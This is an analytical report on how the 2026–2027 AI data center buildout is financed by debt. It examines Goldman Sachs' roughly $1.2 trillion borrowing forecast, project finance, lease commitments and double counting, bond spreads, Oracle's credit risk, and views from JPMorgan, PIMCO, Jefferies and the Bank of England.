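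The forecast for buildings looks safer because the market would only need to double to meet it. Higher interest rates would require higher rents, though, and if tenants refused to pay them, developers would have to borrow less and put in more of their own money. If chip lending grew at the same rate as lending for buildings, it would reach about $106 billion and the total would be $331 billion, not much above Goldman's old forecast of $300 billion.

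Goldman has a direct interest in chip lending because it was reportedly in talks in August with potential investors in Nvidia's platform (PYMNTS, *Goldman Sachs Mobilizes Investors for Nvidia’s $500 Billion AI Infrastructure Push*, 2026).

### Commitments are not debt

Project finance is debt, but a commitment is only a promise to pay later, usually for something the other side has yet to deliver. If a developer never finishes a data center, the hyperscaler may never have to pay the rent. Even a bank's commitment to lend isn't debt until the borrower draws on it. The Chicago Fed found that in late 2025 large banks had committed around $450 billion in business loans to AI-related companies, of which borrowers had drawn only $150 billion.

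The Federal Reserve's November report counted more than $1 trillion of leases that had not yet begun at Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle, Lichtenberg reported. It counted another $2 trillion or more of guarantees and take-or-pay contracts, under which a buyer pays even if it doesn't take the goods. The seven companies' debt was likely to pass $800 billion by the end of the year. The Fed cautioned that the commitments and the debt were "not directly comparable", partly because it had added up payments due over many years without discounting them.

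Morgan Stanley had similarly estimated in August that seven companies had roughly $3 trillion in commitments and $770 billion of debt and leases on their balance sheets, according to Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026).

Cape Fear Advisors tried to reproduce the Fed's total from the companies' filings and got $3.18 trillion. Leases that had not begun made up $1.14 trillion, purchase contracts $1.93 trillion and guarantees for other companies only $115 billion. The largest item was Alphabet's $707 billion of contracts for supplies, energy and content, some of which may be unrelated to AI.

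Counts of leases alone are smaller. In February, Moody's found $969 billion of future lease commitments at the five hyperscalers, GlobeSt (2026) reported. About two thirds of that, $662 billion, was for data center leases that had not begun. By July, Moody's put the commitments for data centers still under construction at more than $820 billion, according to Ma. In August, Goldman counted $1.5 trillion of lease commitments, including about $1 trillion for leases that had not begun, according to Longport's *The "Source" of Massive Capital Expenditures*.

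Goldman has also estimated that $685 billion of off-balance-sheet commitments will fall due by the end of 2027. The split between rent and equipment orders is unclear, but it can't be mostly rent, because even $1.5 trillion of rent spread evenly over 15 years would come to just $100 billion a year.

If the $685 billion consists largely of orders for chips and servers, the companies will pay it as they take delivery, and much of it will already be in Goldman's capex forecasts. If it is instead the full value of leases that begin by the end of 2027, the companies will record new liabilities but pay the rent over many years, and developers will already have borrowed much of the money for the buildings. In either case, the hyperscalers would not have to borrow an extra $685 billion by the end of 2027, though they may borrow to pay part of it.

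### Counting one data center twice

Suppose the hyperscaler in the $10 billion example signs a four-year lease and guarantees up to $6.5 billion of the building's value. The project company raises its $8 billion by selling bonds.

| What an analyst might count | Amount | Who owes it |
|---|---|---|
| AI-related bonds | $8 billion | The project company |
| Project finance | $8 billion | The project company, for the same bonds |
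| Lease commitments | $4 billion | The hyperscaler, once the lease begins |
| Guarantees | Up to $6.5 billion | The hyperscaler, if it leaves and the building has lost value |
| **Sum** | **$26.5 billion** | |

The data center cost $10 billion, and the only debt is the $8 billion of bonds. The lease and the guarantee exist mainly to ensure that the project company can repay those bonds, so they don't provide more money for construction.

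Bonds and project finance overlap a lot. In April 2026, project finance for data center buildings made up 40 percent of new investment-grade AI debt and 85 percent of new high-yield AI debt, according to Morgan Stanley figures in Økonomisk Ugebrev. The Fed's count of more than $680 billion for 2026 already includes project finance, so adding Goldman's $150 billion would count many deals twice.

Leases and guarantees can overlap too. Cape Fear Advisors points out that Meta counts both Hyperion's rent and its value guarantee when calculating its own maximum exposure. Meta could in theory owe both, so adding them is a reasonable way to estimate the most it could lose, but not how much anyone borrowed to build the campus. Purchase contracts can overlap in a similar way, because Nvidia's $279 billion of commitments to its suppliers may pay for parts of the same chips that Microsoft or Meta has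 promised to buy.

Goldman's forecasts of $420 billion in hyperscaler bonds and $545 billion in project finance should overlap much less, because different companies owe the debt. Together they come to $965 billion for 2027. But the bond forecast is the older of the two, and the combined total will be lower if project companies take over some of the borrowing Goldman had expected from the hyperscalers.

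## Can lenders absorb the debt, and at what price?

Investors kept buying the hyperscalers' bonds throughout 2026 but demanded higher yields as the year went on. The extra cost is still small for companies like Amazon and Alphabet, but Oracle and junk-rated developers pay much more. Goldman expects spreads to widen modestly in 2027 and advises clients to hold less technology debt than the market average.

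### Why a safe borrower can still pay more

Many funds limit how much they lend to any one company, so a fund manager who is sure that Amazon will repay its debts may still refuse to buy more of its bonds. A $10 billion fund with a 2 percent limit, for example, can't buy more once it holds $200 million of Amazon bonds, however good the price. Once funds reach their limits, Amazon has to attract other buyers, usually by offering a higher yield.

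Many funds also follow an index, a list of bonds in which companies with more debt have more weight. By mid-October, nine AI companies, including chipmakers, made up over 6 percent of the investment-grade index, up from less than 4 percent a year earlier, cnyes reported. As this share grows, funds that copy the index have to buy more AI bonds, and they must sell other bonds to do so unless savers give them new money. Managers who choose their own bonds can hold less AI debt than the index does.

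The hyperscalers have also sold many very long bonds, which appeal mainly to insurers and pension funds. According to Papai's figures in 赵, AI borrowers accounted for 42 percent of investment-grade bonds longer than 15 years in the first half of 2026, more than twice their share of the whole market.

Repayments on old tech bonds will give investors little of the money they need to buy new ones. When a bank repays an old bond, investors often put the money into its next one. Banks reportedly have roughly $180 billion of debt falling due, four times the $45 billion that hyperscalers and chipmakers must repay in 2027 and 2028. If half of the $45 billion falls due in 2027 and the companies sell the $340 billion of bonds that Papai expected, investors will get back about $7 for every $100 they lend.

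High interest rates have helped the borrowers find buyers. In a June video (Goldman Sachs, 2026), Max Lukianchikov of the bank's trading division said investors were focusing on a total yield of almost 6 percent and were not worried about the companies' health. An insurer that has promised its customers 5 percent can make money on a 6 percent bond even if most of that yield comes from the government rate. Lynam also expected insurers and pension funds to support the market, despite the tension between very low spreads and economic conditions that had clearly worsened, according to Bloomberg Law's *Goldman’s Lynam Sees ‘Uncomfortable Tension’ in Credit Market* (2026). Some of this demand could disappear if government yields fell.

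### From full order books to higher concessions

Spreads had begun to widen in late 2025. Between 1 September and 14 November that year, they widened by 48 basis points for Oracle, 15 for Meta and 10 for Alphabet, according to Bank of America figures in Fortune (2025). Demand for new bonds was still very strong then and weakened only in the spring and summer of 2026.

| Date | Bonds | Orders per dollar of bonds |
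|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Meta, $30 billion | $4.20 |
| February 2026 | Hyperscalers, Apollo's figure | Nearly $5 |
| March 2026 | Amazon | $3.20 |
| July 2026 | Amazon, $25 billion | $2.50 |
| July 2026 | Hyperscalers, Apollo's figure | Under $2 |

The Meta order figures come from IESE Insight and the rest from Ma (2026), in *The AI boom is increasingly built on debt*. Amazon's ratio was higher than the July figure from Apollo, an investment firm, so Apollo probably included other sales or counted orders differently. Over the same months, the ratio for all investment-grade bonds fell by only about half a point, so investors were mostly losing interest in the hyperscalers' debt, not in company debt generally.

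Order books exaggerate these swings because investors who expect to receive only part of their order often ask for more than they want, then stop doing so when bonds become easy to get. A borrower with $2 of orders for every $1 of bonds still sells the whole issue, but it may have to offer a larger new-issue concession, the extra yield on a new bond over the company's existing ones. Amazon offered a concession of 18 to 21 basis points on its longest bonds in July.

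That month Papai wrote that $75 billion of AI bonds in the previous month had left investors struggling. He thought it would now take $25 billion to strain the market, down from more than $75 billion before. This was a trader's judgment, but it had some support in prices. In one week, the spread on Alphabet's 10-year bonds rose by 12 basis points and Meta's by 16, while the average for investment-grade bonds rose by 2.

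Papai thought the market could absorb more if companies slowed their bond sales and gave clearer notice of them, or used a wider range of currencies and maturities. Banks and private funds could also take a larger share. Otherwise, bond prices would have to fall until new buyers came in, and he worried that the fall could spread to shares and other companies' bonds.

By September, bond buyers were cautious about AI companies but bid strongly for banks and industrial firms, according to KSL's *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt*. Lower-rated borrowers had even more difficulty borrowing. CleanSpark, which was developing a data center for Meta, had to offer investors big concessions, according to The Information's *Meta Data Center Deal Tests Limits of AI Debt Markets*.

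The large sales then stopped, and nobody sold an AI bond of more than $3 billion from the start of September to mid-October. The average investment-grade spread rose by only 1 basis point between 15 August and 15 October, even though the Federal Reserve had started raising interest rates again. Early in the previous two rounds of rate rises, spreads had widened by 27 and 15 basis points. Papai attributed the small rise mainly to the lack of new AI debt. He also saw growing confidence in companies outside AI, which could explain some of it.

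The calm in the bond market ended when the five hyperscalers sold $67 billion of bonds in about a week. 华尔街见闻, citing Lynam, reported that AI deals in early November carried an average concession of about 18 basis points. Other borrowers paid less than 7 basis points, and AI borrowers had paid an average of about 8 since the start of 2025.

For a company selling $25 billion of bonds, the 11-basis-point gap between AI and other borrowers costs $27.5 million a year. Amazon spent almost three thousand times that amount on property and equipment in the third quarter alone. Concessions of this size are therefore unlikely to make the strongest companies build less.

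Existing bondholders have more to lose. If a wider spread raises the yield on a new 30-year bond from 6 to 6.5 percent, the bond's price falls by about 6.6 percent, more than a year's interest. AI spreads widened by more than 50 basis points in the year to September, according to Papai. By early November, dollar investment-grade bonds as a whole had returned just 0.1 percentage points more than US government bonds in 2026. Investors who have earned so little for taking extra risk have good reason to demand wider spreads when they next lend.

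On 5 November the Nasdaq 100 fell 6.4 percent after Democratic victories in the US midterm elections raised fears of restrictions on data centers. The fall could have hurt bonds too, because some insurers' confidence in AI debt rests partly on the companies' stock market value. But a week later, Alphabet's first bonds in Hong Kong and Singapore dollars drew early orders of about US$5 billion, according to AsiaOne's *Alphabet's debut Hong Kong, Singapore bond sales draw about $6.4b* (2026). That total included orders from the banks arranging the sales, so demand from outside investors was lower.

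Dollar investment-grade spreads ended November only 6 basis points wider, 金融界 reported, and lower than they had been about three quarters of the time since the 2008 financial crisis. Papai's July warning about $25 billion of supply was therefore too pessimistic for the market as a whole, which absorbed more than twice that amount in a week. Conditions were far worse for the weakest companies, with spreads on CCC bonds, near the bottom of junk, passing 1,200 basis points, though many of those borrowers have nothing to do with AI.

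No large hyperscaler bond sale was reported in the first days of December, when Goldman expected the usual seasonal lull. On 4 December, S&P said that credit was unlikely to shut off entirely in 2027, but that weaker borrowers could pay more and lose access to the market sooner (EconoTimes' *S&P Warns AI Buildout Could Raise Credit Risks in 2027* (2026)).

### How much more debt could the companies carry?

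Lynam's August figure of roughly $2 trillion of extra debt is about four times her July estimate. She calculated then that raising the hyperscalers' debt to the level of the large US banks would add about $510 billion.

The figures seem to measure different limits. The $2 trillion depends on how much debt the companies' earnings could support. The $510 billion is closer to how much investors would be willing to hold, which may be far less than the companies could repay. Large banks are among the biggest borrowers in the bond market, so the amount of their debt that investors already own is a rough guide to how much they might accept from Amazon or Meta.

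On the lower figure of $510 billion, the hyperscalers could run out of room to borrow within a year. They sold about $100 billion of bonds between July and mid-November, which would leave around $410 billion. In early November, Goldman forecast that they would sell $440 billion in 2027. If the $510 billion covers only dollar bonds and the companies sell 70 percent of the 2027 total in dollars, about $120 billion of room would remain at the end of the year. The hyperscalers' debt could exceed the banks', since investors may accept larger holdings of companies with better ratings, but they would probably want a higher yield.

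Goldman's November forecast of $740 billion in AI debt combined the $440 billion with $300 billion of project finance. It left out neoclouds, chipmakers and utilities. Replacing the $300 billion with Goldman's later project finance forecast of $545 billion raises the total to $985 billion. That fits the "nearly $1 trillion" of new AI debt in 2027 that Goldman strategist Sara Grut mentioned in late November.

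Older estimates of how much the companies could borrow are out of date. In December 2025, Bank of America expected the five hyperscalers' debt to equal 0.75 times their operating cash flow that year, down from 0.94 in 2023, Fortune reported. The bank forecast capex of $632 billion in 2029, but the companies were on course to spend about $800 billion in 2026.

The hyperscalers' leverage, presumably debt divided by annual earnings, doubled from 0.9 in the third quarter of 2025 to 1.8 by mid-2026, according to Morgan Stanley figures that 赵 cited in July. It was rising by about 0.3 a quarter, a pace that would bring it to 3.6 by the end of 2027. It would rise more slowly if new data centers began to earn money or the companies sold more shares.

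Goldman is fairly relaxed about credit ratings. In November, Lynam pointed out that most AI-related companies were in the upper part of the investment-grade range. Even if rating agencies downgraded them by several steps, they would be unlikely to lose access to the bond market. She compared them to drugmakers a decade ago, whose ratings drifted down slowly.

Her view of ratings is consistent with the $510 billion estimate, because a company can keep a good rating while its borrowing costs rise. She also thought the ratings would come under pressure unless there was evidence before 2028 that AI was earning money. S&P had already warned of possible downgrades for Meta and Broadcom in late October by lowering its outlook for both, citing their off-balance-sheet obligations.

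### Why Oracle is different

Most hyperscalers have credit ratings in the A to AA range. Oracle's rating is in the BBB range, so a downgrade of one to three steps would make its bonds junk.

AFP put Oracle's debt at $125 billion in October. Tiarsmith (2026), in *AI Companies' Debt Now Equals 68% of New Long-Term U.S. Treasury Borrowing*, gives its operating cash flow as $32 billion and its capex as $55.7 billion. Oracle's debt was nearly four times its operating cash flow, while Bank of America expected a ratio of 0.75 for the five companies together in 2025. Amazon's capex also far exceeded its operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, but Amazon generates much more cash to support its debt. Bank of America expected Oracle's free cash flow to stay negative until 2029.

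The price of insuring Oracle's debt shows how risky investors think it is. The buyer of a credit default swap pays an annual fee and receives a payout if the company fails to repay its debts. In October, the fee for five-year swaps on Oracle reached a record 261 basis points, or $261,000 a year to insure $10 million of debt. The fee for Broadcom also reached a record, at 136 basis points.

A fee of 261 basis points for default protection would be fair if the risk of default were about 4.4 percent a year and lenders recovered 40 cents on the dollar. The real risk is probably lower, because the seller wants a profit and investors worried about AI debt in general may bid up the price. Papai reported growing interest in this protection, including from people who had last traded it before the 2008 crisis.

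A downgrade of Oracle to junk would affect other borrowers too. Its debt equals a third of the high-yield bonds that Goldman expects companies to sell in the United States in 2027. The high-yield market, which is much smaller than the investment-grade market, might have to absorb a large part of that debt while also funding data center developers. Mark Malek of Siebert Financial warned in AFP's story that trouble at Oracle could spread across AI finance. Still, Oracle sold bonds in the busy week around the start of November despite the high price of insuring its debt.

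### Does AI debt raise the US government's borrowing costs?

AFP's story in Hürriyet Daily News includes a claim that AI debt is starting to crowd out demand for US government bonds (Treasuries). Malek said an investor who would normally buy a Treasury might buy a Microsoft bond instead. With fewer buyers, the government has to offer a higher yield. The yield on 10-year Treasuries was above 5.3 percent in early October, the highest since 2002.

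The best-known figure supporting this idea comes from Cembalest at JPMorgan. He estimated that long-term debt from the five hyperscalers and Nvidia equaled 68 percent of the Treasury's new long-term borrowing in 2026 up to September.

Cembalest adjusted the amounts because longer bonds expose investors to more interest-rate risk. If yields rise from 6 to 7 percent, a 10-year bond paying 6 percent loses about 7 percent of its value, while a similar 30-year bond loses about 12.5 percent. So $10 billion of 30-year bonds carries about as much risk as $18 billion of 10-year bonds, and $10 billion of 3-year bonds carries about as much as $4 billion of 10-year bonds. Measured this way, the long-term part of the companies' $320 billion of debt came to about $303 billion. That was 68 percent of the Treasury's total, which implies a Treasury total of about $446 billion.

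The comparison shows that the companies had become large competitors for buyers of long bonds, but not how much they raised Treasury yields. The US government also borrows heavily through short-term debt, and its deficit was on track to reach $2 trillion in the 2026 fiscal year, Ma reported. The companies' $320 billion is about 16 percent of that. Tiarsmith treats Goldman's similar count of AI bonds as independent support for the JPMorgan figure. But both banks counted many of the same bond sales, so their agreement confirms the amount of debt, not its effect on yields.

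The timing also weakens the claim. Treasury yields peaked in early October, about a month after large AI bond sales stopped. Investors knew that more AI debt was coming and may have demanded higher yields in advance, but other causes fit the dates better. The war against Iran and high energy prices were pushing up inflation, which makes fixed interest payments worth less. The Federal Reserve was raising rates. Hedge funds, which held 7 percent of Treasuries at the end of 2025, had since reduced their share, and the government had more debt to sell.

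AI borrowing probably adds something to long-term yields, since insurers and pension funds can't put the same money into both AI debt and other bonds. Chris Della Fave told AFP that, because of AI debt, he wouldn't expect yields to fall dramatically even if the war and the oil market settled down. But neither he nor Malek estimated the size of the effect, and there is stronger evidence that inflation and government deficits are the main causes of high yields.

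### Goldman's forecast for spreads in 2027

In its credit outlook of 18 November, Goldman predicted slightly wider spreads on both investment-grade and high-yield bonds in the United States and Europe. According to 金融界, the bank cited a crowded election calendar, energy risks and an unfavourable balance of supply and demand. It expected AI debt to keep moving separately from the rest of the market, and it preferred banks, healthcare and energy companies to technology.

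Goldman forecast that dollar investment-grade bonds would return 0.5 percent less than Treasuries in 2027, 金融界 reported. The median since the financial crisis was 2 percent more. The forecast suggests that "slightly wider" spreads means an increase of roughly 20 basis points. With a spread of about 0.9 percent, the bonds would return about 0.9 percent more than Treasuries if nothing changed. If they lose about 7 percent of their value for each percentage point that spreads widen, a 20-basis-point increase would lower their value by 1.4 percent, so they would return 0.5 percent less than Treasuries.

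Goldman therefore downgraded dollar investment-grade bonds from neutral to underweight, meaning investors should hold less of them than usual. Within that market, it recommended BBB bonds over those rated A or higher. Investors normally move into higher-rated bonds when they expect trouble, but in 2026 the highest-rated companies accounted for an unusually large share of borrowing. Companies rated AA or AAA sold 22 percent of the year's dollar investment-grade bonds, a record in Goldman's data.

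At the start of the year, spreads on AA bonds had been lower only 9 percent of the time since 2010. By November they had risen to the midpoint of their range over that period. That is an ordinary price for AA debt, although no other investment-grade rating had spreads as wide compared with its own history. If Goldman is right about 2027, the strongest hyperscalers will be able to borrow what they need, and their lenders will bear much of the cost through lower bond prices.

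## How have other analysts responded?

Few people have responded publicly to Goldman's forecast, and most published comments are about AI debt in general. No analyst is known to have endorsed or disputed $1.2 trillion as an amount of borrowing. JPMorgan, which has the most detailed rival forecast for 2027, expects AI companies to raise about $540 billion to $550 billion from bonds, leveraged finance and securitised debt, less than half of AFP's figure.

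### Comments on the forecast itself

AFP's story quotes Chris Della Fave and Mark Malek but doesn't report what either man thinks of Goldman's $1.2 trillion forecast. In Hürriyet Daily News, Della Fave's comment that "This is not something that we've seen before" comes right after the forecast, but he goes on to talk about AI's share of corporate bond issuance, not about 2027. Malek discusses how the borrowing affects interest rates and what could go wrong.

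Reporters who compared Goldman's $1.2 trillion figure with another forecast treated the figure as spending. In late November, 财联社 contrasted Goldman's forecast that hyperscaler capex would grow by 50 percent, to $1.2 trillion, with one from Entext, a London research firm, that it would grow by about 25 percent. At Entext's rate, capex would rise from $800 billion to $1 trillion. With Goldman's 35 percent debt share, the hyperscalers would then sell $350 billion of bonds instead of $420 billion.

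The most direct challenge to Goldman's debt forecasts is over the $545 billion of project finance. Some observers doubt that chipmakers will guarantee enough of the loans.

### Other forecasts of AI debt

JPMorgan published its forecast for 2027 in late November. According to 中财网's *摩根大通：2027年AI债融资4500亿后进入平台期* (2026), the bank expects companies to raise $450 billion for AI in the public investment-grade market, up from $368 billion in 2026. It expects another $65 billion from leveraged finance and $25 billion to $35 billion from securitised debt.

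The $368 billion probably includes chipmakers or data center developers, since the hyperscalers had sold only about $295 billion of bonds by mid-November. Goldman's $440 billion covers only the five hyperscalers, so JPMorgan seems to expect less hyperscaler borrowing in 2027 than Goldman does.

| Forecaster | Date in 2026 | Borrowers | Kinds of debt | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of America | March | Five hyperscalers | New debt | $175 billion | Not given |
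| Morgan Stanley | June | AI-related borrowers worldwide | AI-related debt | Over $570 billion | Unclear |
| JPMorgan | August | Hyperscalers | Bonds, possibly including data center finance | $317 billion | Not given |
| JPMorgan | November | Companies investing in AI | Public investment-grade debt | $368 billion | $450 billion |
| JPMorgan | November | Companies investing in AI | Leveraged finance and securitised debt | Not given | $90 billion to $100 billion |
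| Goldman Sachs | November | Five hyperscalers | Investment-grade bonds | $250 billion (July forecast) | $440 billion |
| Goldman Sachs | November | AI projects | Project finance | About $150 billion by mid-November | $545 billion |

JPMorgan's longer forecast suggests that its 2027 figures leave out some borrowing. The bank expects the industry to spend $7 trillion building 151 gigawatts of data centers from 2027 to 2031. Equity would provide $2.9 trillion, mostly from the companies' own cash flow. If that equity is part of the $7 trillion, the remaining $4.1 trillion averages $820 billion a year. Either borrowing will rise well above its 2027 level, or private credit and bank loans will provide money that the 2027 figures don't count. In the second case, JPMorgan and Goldman disagree less than the table suggests.

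A US News article about a June forecast from Morgan Stanley is too ambiguous to use as a forecast for 2027. *Morgan Stanley sees AI debt issuance more than doubling* reports that the bank expected over $570 billion of AI-related debt in 2026 and projected issuance to "more than double next year". The phrase more likely compares 2026 with 2025, because $570 billion is two and a half times the $226 billion that one count gives for 2025. If "next year" means 2027, the forecast is for more than $1.14 trillion, which would make it the only other known forecast close to AFP's number.

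Forecasts for 2026 give some idea of how reliable such numbers are. In March, Tracy (2026) reported for Reuters that Bank of America had raised its estimate of the hyperscalers' new debt from $140 billion to $175 billion. By mid-November, the hyperscalers had borrowed about 70 percent more than the higher estimate. In February, Barclays forecast that borrowing across the whole US investment-grade market could exceed $2 trillion.

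JPMorgan's August forecast of $317 billion in hyperscaler debt looks much higher than Goldman's July forecast of $250 billion. But 金融界's *小摩：AI资本开支持续扩张 科技企业今年发债规模或达5400亿美元* (2026), which reports the JPMorgan forecast, also mentions $85 billion of data center project finance and doesn't make clear whether the $317 billion includes it. If it does, JPMorgan expected only $232 billion of other hyperscaler debt, less than Goldman's forecast.

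The best-known 2027 figures from S&P and Moody's are for capex, and S&P's announcement of its forecast gives no total for new debt.

### Can the companies' earnings support the debt?

JPMorgan has argued most often that the hyperscalers can borrow more. In August it estimated that they could issue about $1.7 trillion more high-grade debt, according to ANI's *Hyperscalers Have $1.7T Debt Capacity for AI* (2026). It thought AI bonds had weakened because investors wanted a better price, not because the market couldn't absorb more debt. A few weeks later, Stephanie Aliaga of J.P. Morgan Asset Management estimated that six companies could borrow about $1.5 trillion more. She said they still had less debt relative to their earnings than the average investment-grade company, as reported in 金融界's *AI基建“烧钱”或达5.5万亿美元* (2026). She also thought debt was a sensible way to pay for data centers that would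 be used for five or ten years or longer.

Matt Brill, who runs North American investment-grade credit at the fund manager Invesco, calculates in *Who pays for the AI revolution?* (2026) that the hyperscalers' debt has risen by $365 billion since the end of 2024, while their annual earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation (EBITDA) have risen by $323 billion. Brill cites a projection that EBITDA will grow by 30 percent a year from 2026 to 2029, which would more than double it. The companies could then double their debt without owing more relative to their earnings.

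EBITDA is a generous measure of tech companies' earnings because it leaves out the cost of chips wearing out. Suppose a company borrows $10 billion at 6 percent to buy chips that last five years, and the chips earn $3 billion a year after running costs. EBITDA rises by $3 billion. But the chips lose $2 billion of value a year and the interest costs $600 million, so the company is only $400 million better off before tax.

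Brill's figures are also hard to reconcile with Morgan Stanley's, which show the hyperscalers' leverage rising from 0.9 to 1.8 in less than a year. Leverage could not have risen that much if debt grew by only $1.13 for each extra dollar of annual earnings. Morgan Stanley may count leases as debt, or use a narrower measure of earnings.

JPMorgan later qualified its optimism. Both Chinese accounts of the November forecast describe the debt market as close to capacity, three months after the bank saw room for $1.7 trillion. The companies had borrowed far less than that in between. As with Lynam's two estimates, the explanation may be that the companies could repay far more debt than investors are willing to hold. JPMorgan's credit strategist Erica Spear had already noticed in August that investors worried more about the supply of new bonds than about the borrowers' quality.

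PIMCO concludes that the AI boom is "far more financeable" than the telecom boom of the late 1990s, because the hyperscalers are stronger companies and their capex takes up a smaller share of their operating cash flow. But it points out that telecom companies built too much because internet traffic grew later than they had expected. Equipment makers had also lent their customers the money to buy from them, which made demand look more durable than it was. PIMCO sees a similar risk when AI suppliers help to finance their customers.

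Much of the optimism depends on 2028, when S&P Global Ratings generally assumes in its models that revenue growth will speed up and capex growth will slow. Brill expects the hyperscalers' free cash flow to fall to a low of about minus $200 billion in 2027 and turn positive by 2029. JPMorgan's June forecast, reported by Fortune (2026), implies a similar gap in 2027, with over $900 billion of operating cash flow and more than $1.1 trillion of capex. If revenue arrives two years later than these forecasters assume, the companies will need to keep borrowing heavily after 2027 and will have more debt to refinance.

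These analysts also have a financial interest in the debt. JPMorgan led Amazon's $54 billion bond sale in March and earns fees from such deals, while its asset management arm invests clients' money. PIMCO buys bonds, so it gains from good terms and loses if it lends to the wrong companies. S&P receives fees from the companies whose debt it rates.

### Will credit set the pace of building?

Brill argues that the pace of building depends at least partly on lenders remaining willing to buy the debt, because credit provides much of the money. He expects them to keep buying but to become choosier. They already prefer faster repayment, leases that are harder for tenants to escape, and finished projects over those under construction.

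Those demands could slow a developer considerably. If it can borrow only once a building is finished, it has to pay for construction with its own money or a more expensive loan, which may mean building one data center at a time instead of three.

The argument is weaker for Amazon or Alphabet, which can pay for most of their capex from operations and to which higher yields cost little by comparison. JPMorgan also expects cash-rich hyperscalers to put in more equity as the debt market fills up. Hammond's team at Goldman thought physical shortages, which bond investors can't relieve, could limit spending. Credit is therefore more likely to determine how fast neoclouds and developers build, although this would also affect the hyperscalers, which rent from both.

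Brill's article discloses that Invesco's portfolios may hold debt from the companies he discusses. He writes that he is holding cash to invest as prices fall. A buyer with cash benefits if borrowers believe money is scarce, though higher yields would reduce the value of any bonds Invesco already owns.

JPMorgan's strategists Tarek Hamid and Nathaniel Rosenbaum say that much of the money raised in 2027 will pay for projects in 2028, because data centers take years to build and developers arrange the funding in advance. If credit became scarce in 2027, construction might not slow much until the following year. Heavy borrowing in 2027 would also be consistent with JPMorgan's forecast that quarterly capex will almost stop growing by early 2028.

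### Inflation and contagion

Christopher Wood, a strategist at the investment bank Jefferies, is more worried about the economy than about the companies. Free Press Journal's *US Tech Giants’ AI Boom Drives $223 Billion Bond Surge* summarises his argument from September. He argues that data centers push up prices now by using large amounts of chips, electricity and other real resources, while any savings from AI will come later. The companies also compete with governments for long-term loans, which he says makes it harder to keep long-term interest rates down.

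The article gives no estimate of how much inflation AI has caused, and the war and high energy prices are easier to link to rising prices. Wood himself accepts that AI could eventually lower costs and put pressure on wages.

He also estimates that AI investment accounted for nearly 48 percent of US economic growth in the year to June 2026, so a slowdown in spending could expose weaknesses elsewhere. A forecast by Vicky Redwood of Capital Economics, reported by 财联社, seems much milder. Redwood expects AI investment to fall by about 10 percent in 2028, which would take 0.1 percentage points off US growth and do more harm to the Asian economies that make the equipment.

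The two estimates may be compatible. If the US economy grew by 2 percent in Wood's period, AI investment contributed almost one percentage point. If Redwood's 0.1 points is only the direct effect of the fall in investment, the economy would also lose the one point that AI had been adding, and growth would slow by about 1.1 points.

Wood's warning about inflation and heavy borrowing supports his long-standing recommendation of gold over long-term US government bonds.

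Malek, the chief investment officer of Siebert Financial, worries about a sudden shock. He told AFP that even a moderate slowdown in construction, delays to some projects or disappointing revenue growth could set one off. In his example, Oracle misses a payment and lenders lose confidence in other AI borrowers. The contagion can spread even to companies that aren't in trouble. A fund that loses money on Oracle may have to sell its Amazon bonds to pay back its own investors, which lowers the price of Amazon's debt.

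In August, after S&P had cut Oracle's rating and the company's spreads had risen almost to junk levels, JPMorgan still recommended holding more of its bonds than usual, and Spear said the bank was willing to be patient. JPMorgan was judging that the bonds were cheap enough for their risk, which only partly answers Malek, who was describing what would follow if Oracle did run into trouble. The wider bond market stayed calm after technology shares fell sharply in early November, which is better evidence that trouble would not spread easily, but no large AI borrower had defaulted.

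Della Fave has a narrower concern, that AI debt will keep yields high. His firm's clients may need more advice on raising money when they have to compete with Amazon and Meta for lenders.

### What the Bank of England said

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee has a legal duty to find and reduce risks to the UK financial system as a whole, so its reports concentrate on what might go wrong. The Bank does not sell or arrange bonds for these companies. Its *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 26 June 2026* (2026) opens with vulnerabilities in the prices of risky assets, government debt markets and risky credit, including private credit.

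The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee met again on 25 September, and its *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026) for that month came out a few days before AFP's story. AFP quoted the committee's warning that "the risk of a sharper correction persists", particularly if concerns about AI's development or adoption hurt earnings expectations. The quoted warning is about an abrupt fall in market prices, not about whether borrowing will reach a certain level.

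The Bank of England also estimated the debt. *İngiltere Merkez Bankası’ndan AI ve borç uyarısı* (Oral, 2026) reported that global debt financing AI investment had doubled in a year to $450 billion. *‘Not everybody always wins’* (Dina, 2026) describes the $450 billion as debt issued in 2026. Dina's version is more likely, because the Federal Reserve put the total still outstanding at over $1.1 trillion. The Bank's figure is about $50 billion lower than the one AFP used for nearly the same period.

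Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, warned that the AI boom could cause wider market shocks if company earnings or productivity gains fell short of expectations, according to The News International's *AI boom could trigger severe market shocks, Bank of England warns* (2026).

By late November, the Bank of England had estimated in its half-yearly financial stability report that hyperscalers' AI-related bond issuance would more than double in 2026 to over $305 billion, or around 8 percent of all bonds sold by investment-grade companies, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). Those figures imply a market of about $3.8 trillion, so the Bank was probably counting bonds worldwide. That would explain why its percentage is lower than Vanguard's 11 percent, which covers only the United States.

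The Bank of England acknowledged that AI investment was supporting global growth. According to 信報's *英國央行:AI借貸激增加劇金融體系風險* (2026), it was concerned that the financing had become larger, more complex, more circular and less transparent, which made stress in one area more likely to spread to another. The Federal Reserve's findings about chipmakers' guarantees and the BIS paper on separate project companies describe some of the ways this could happen.

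This is close to Malek's fear of contagion, but the Bank's version doesn't depend on Oracle or any other single company, or on borrowing reaching $1.2 trillion. If an insurer, a private credit fund and a chipmaker are all exposed to the same data center, a tenant that stops paying could hurt all three, even if the industry borrows no more in 2027 than it did in 2026.
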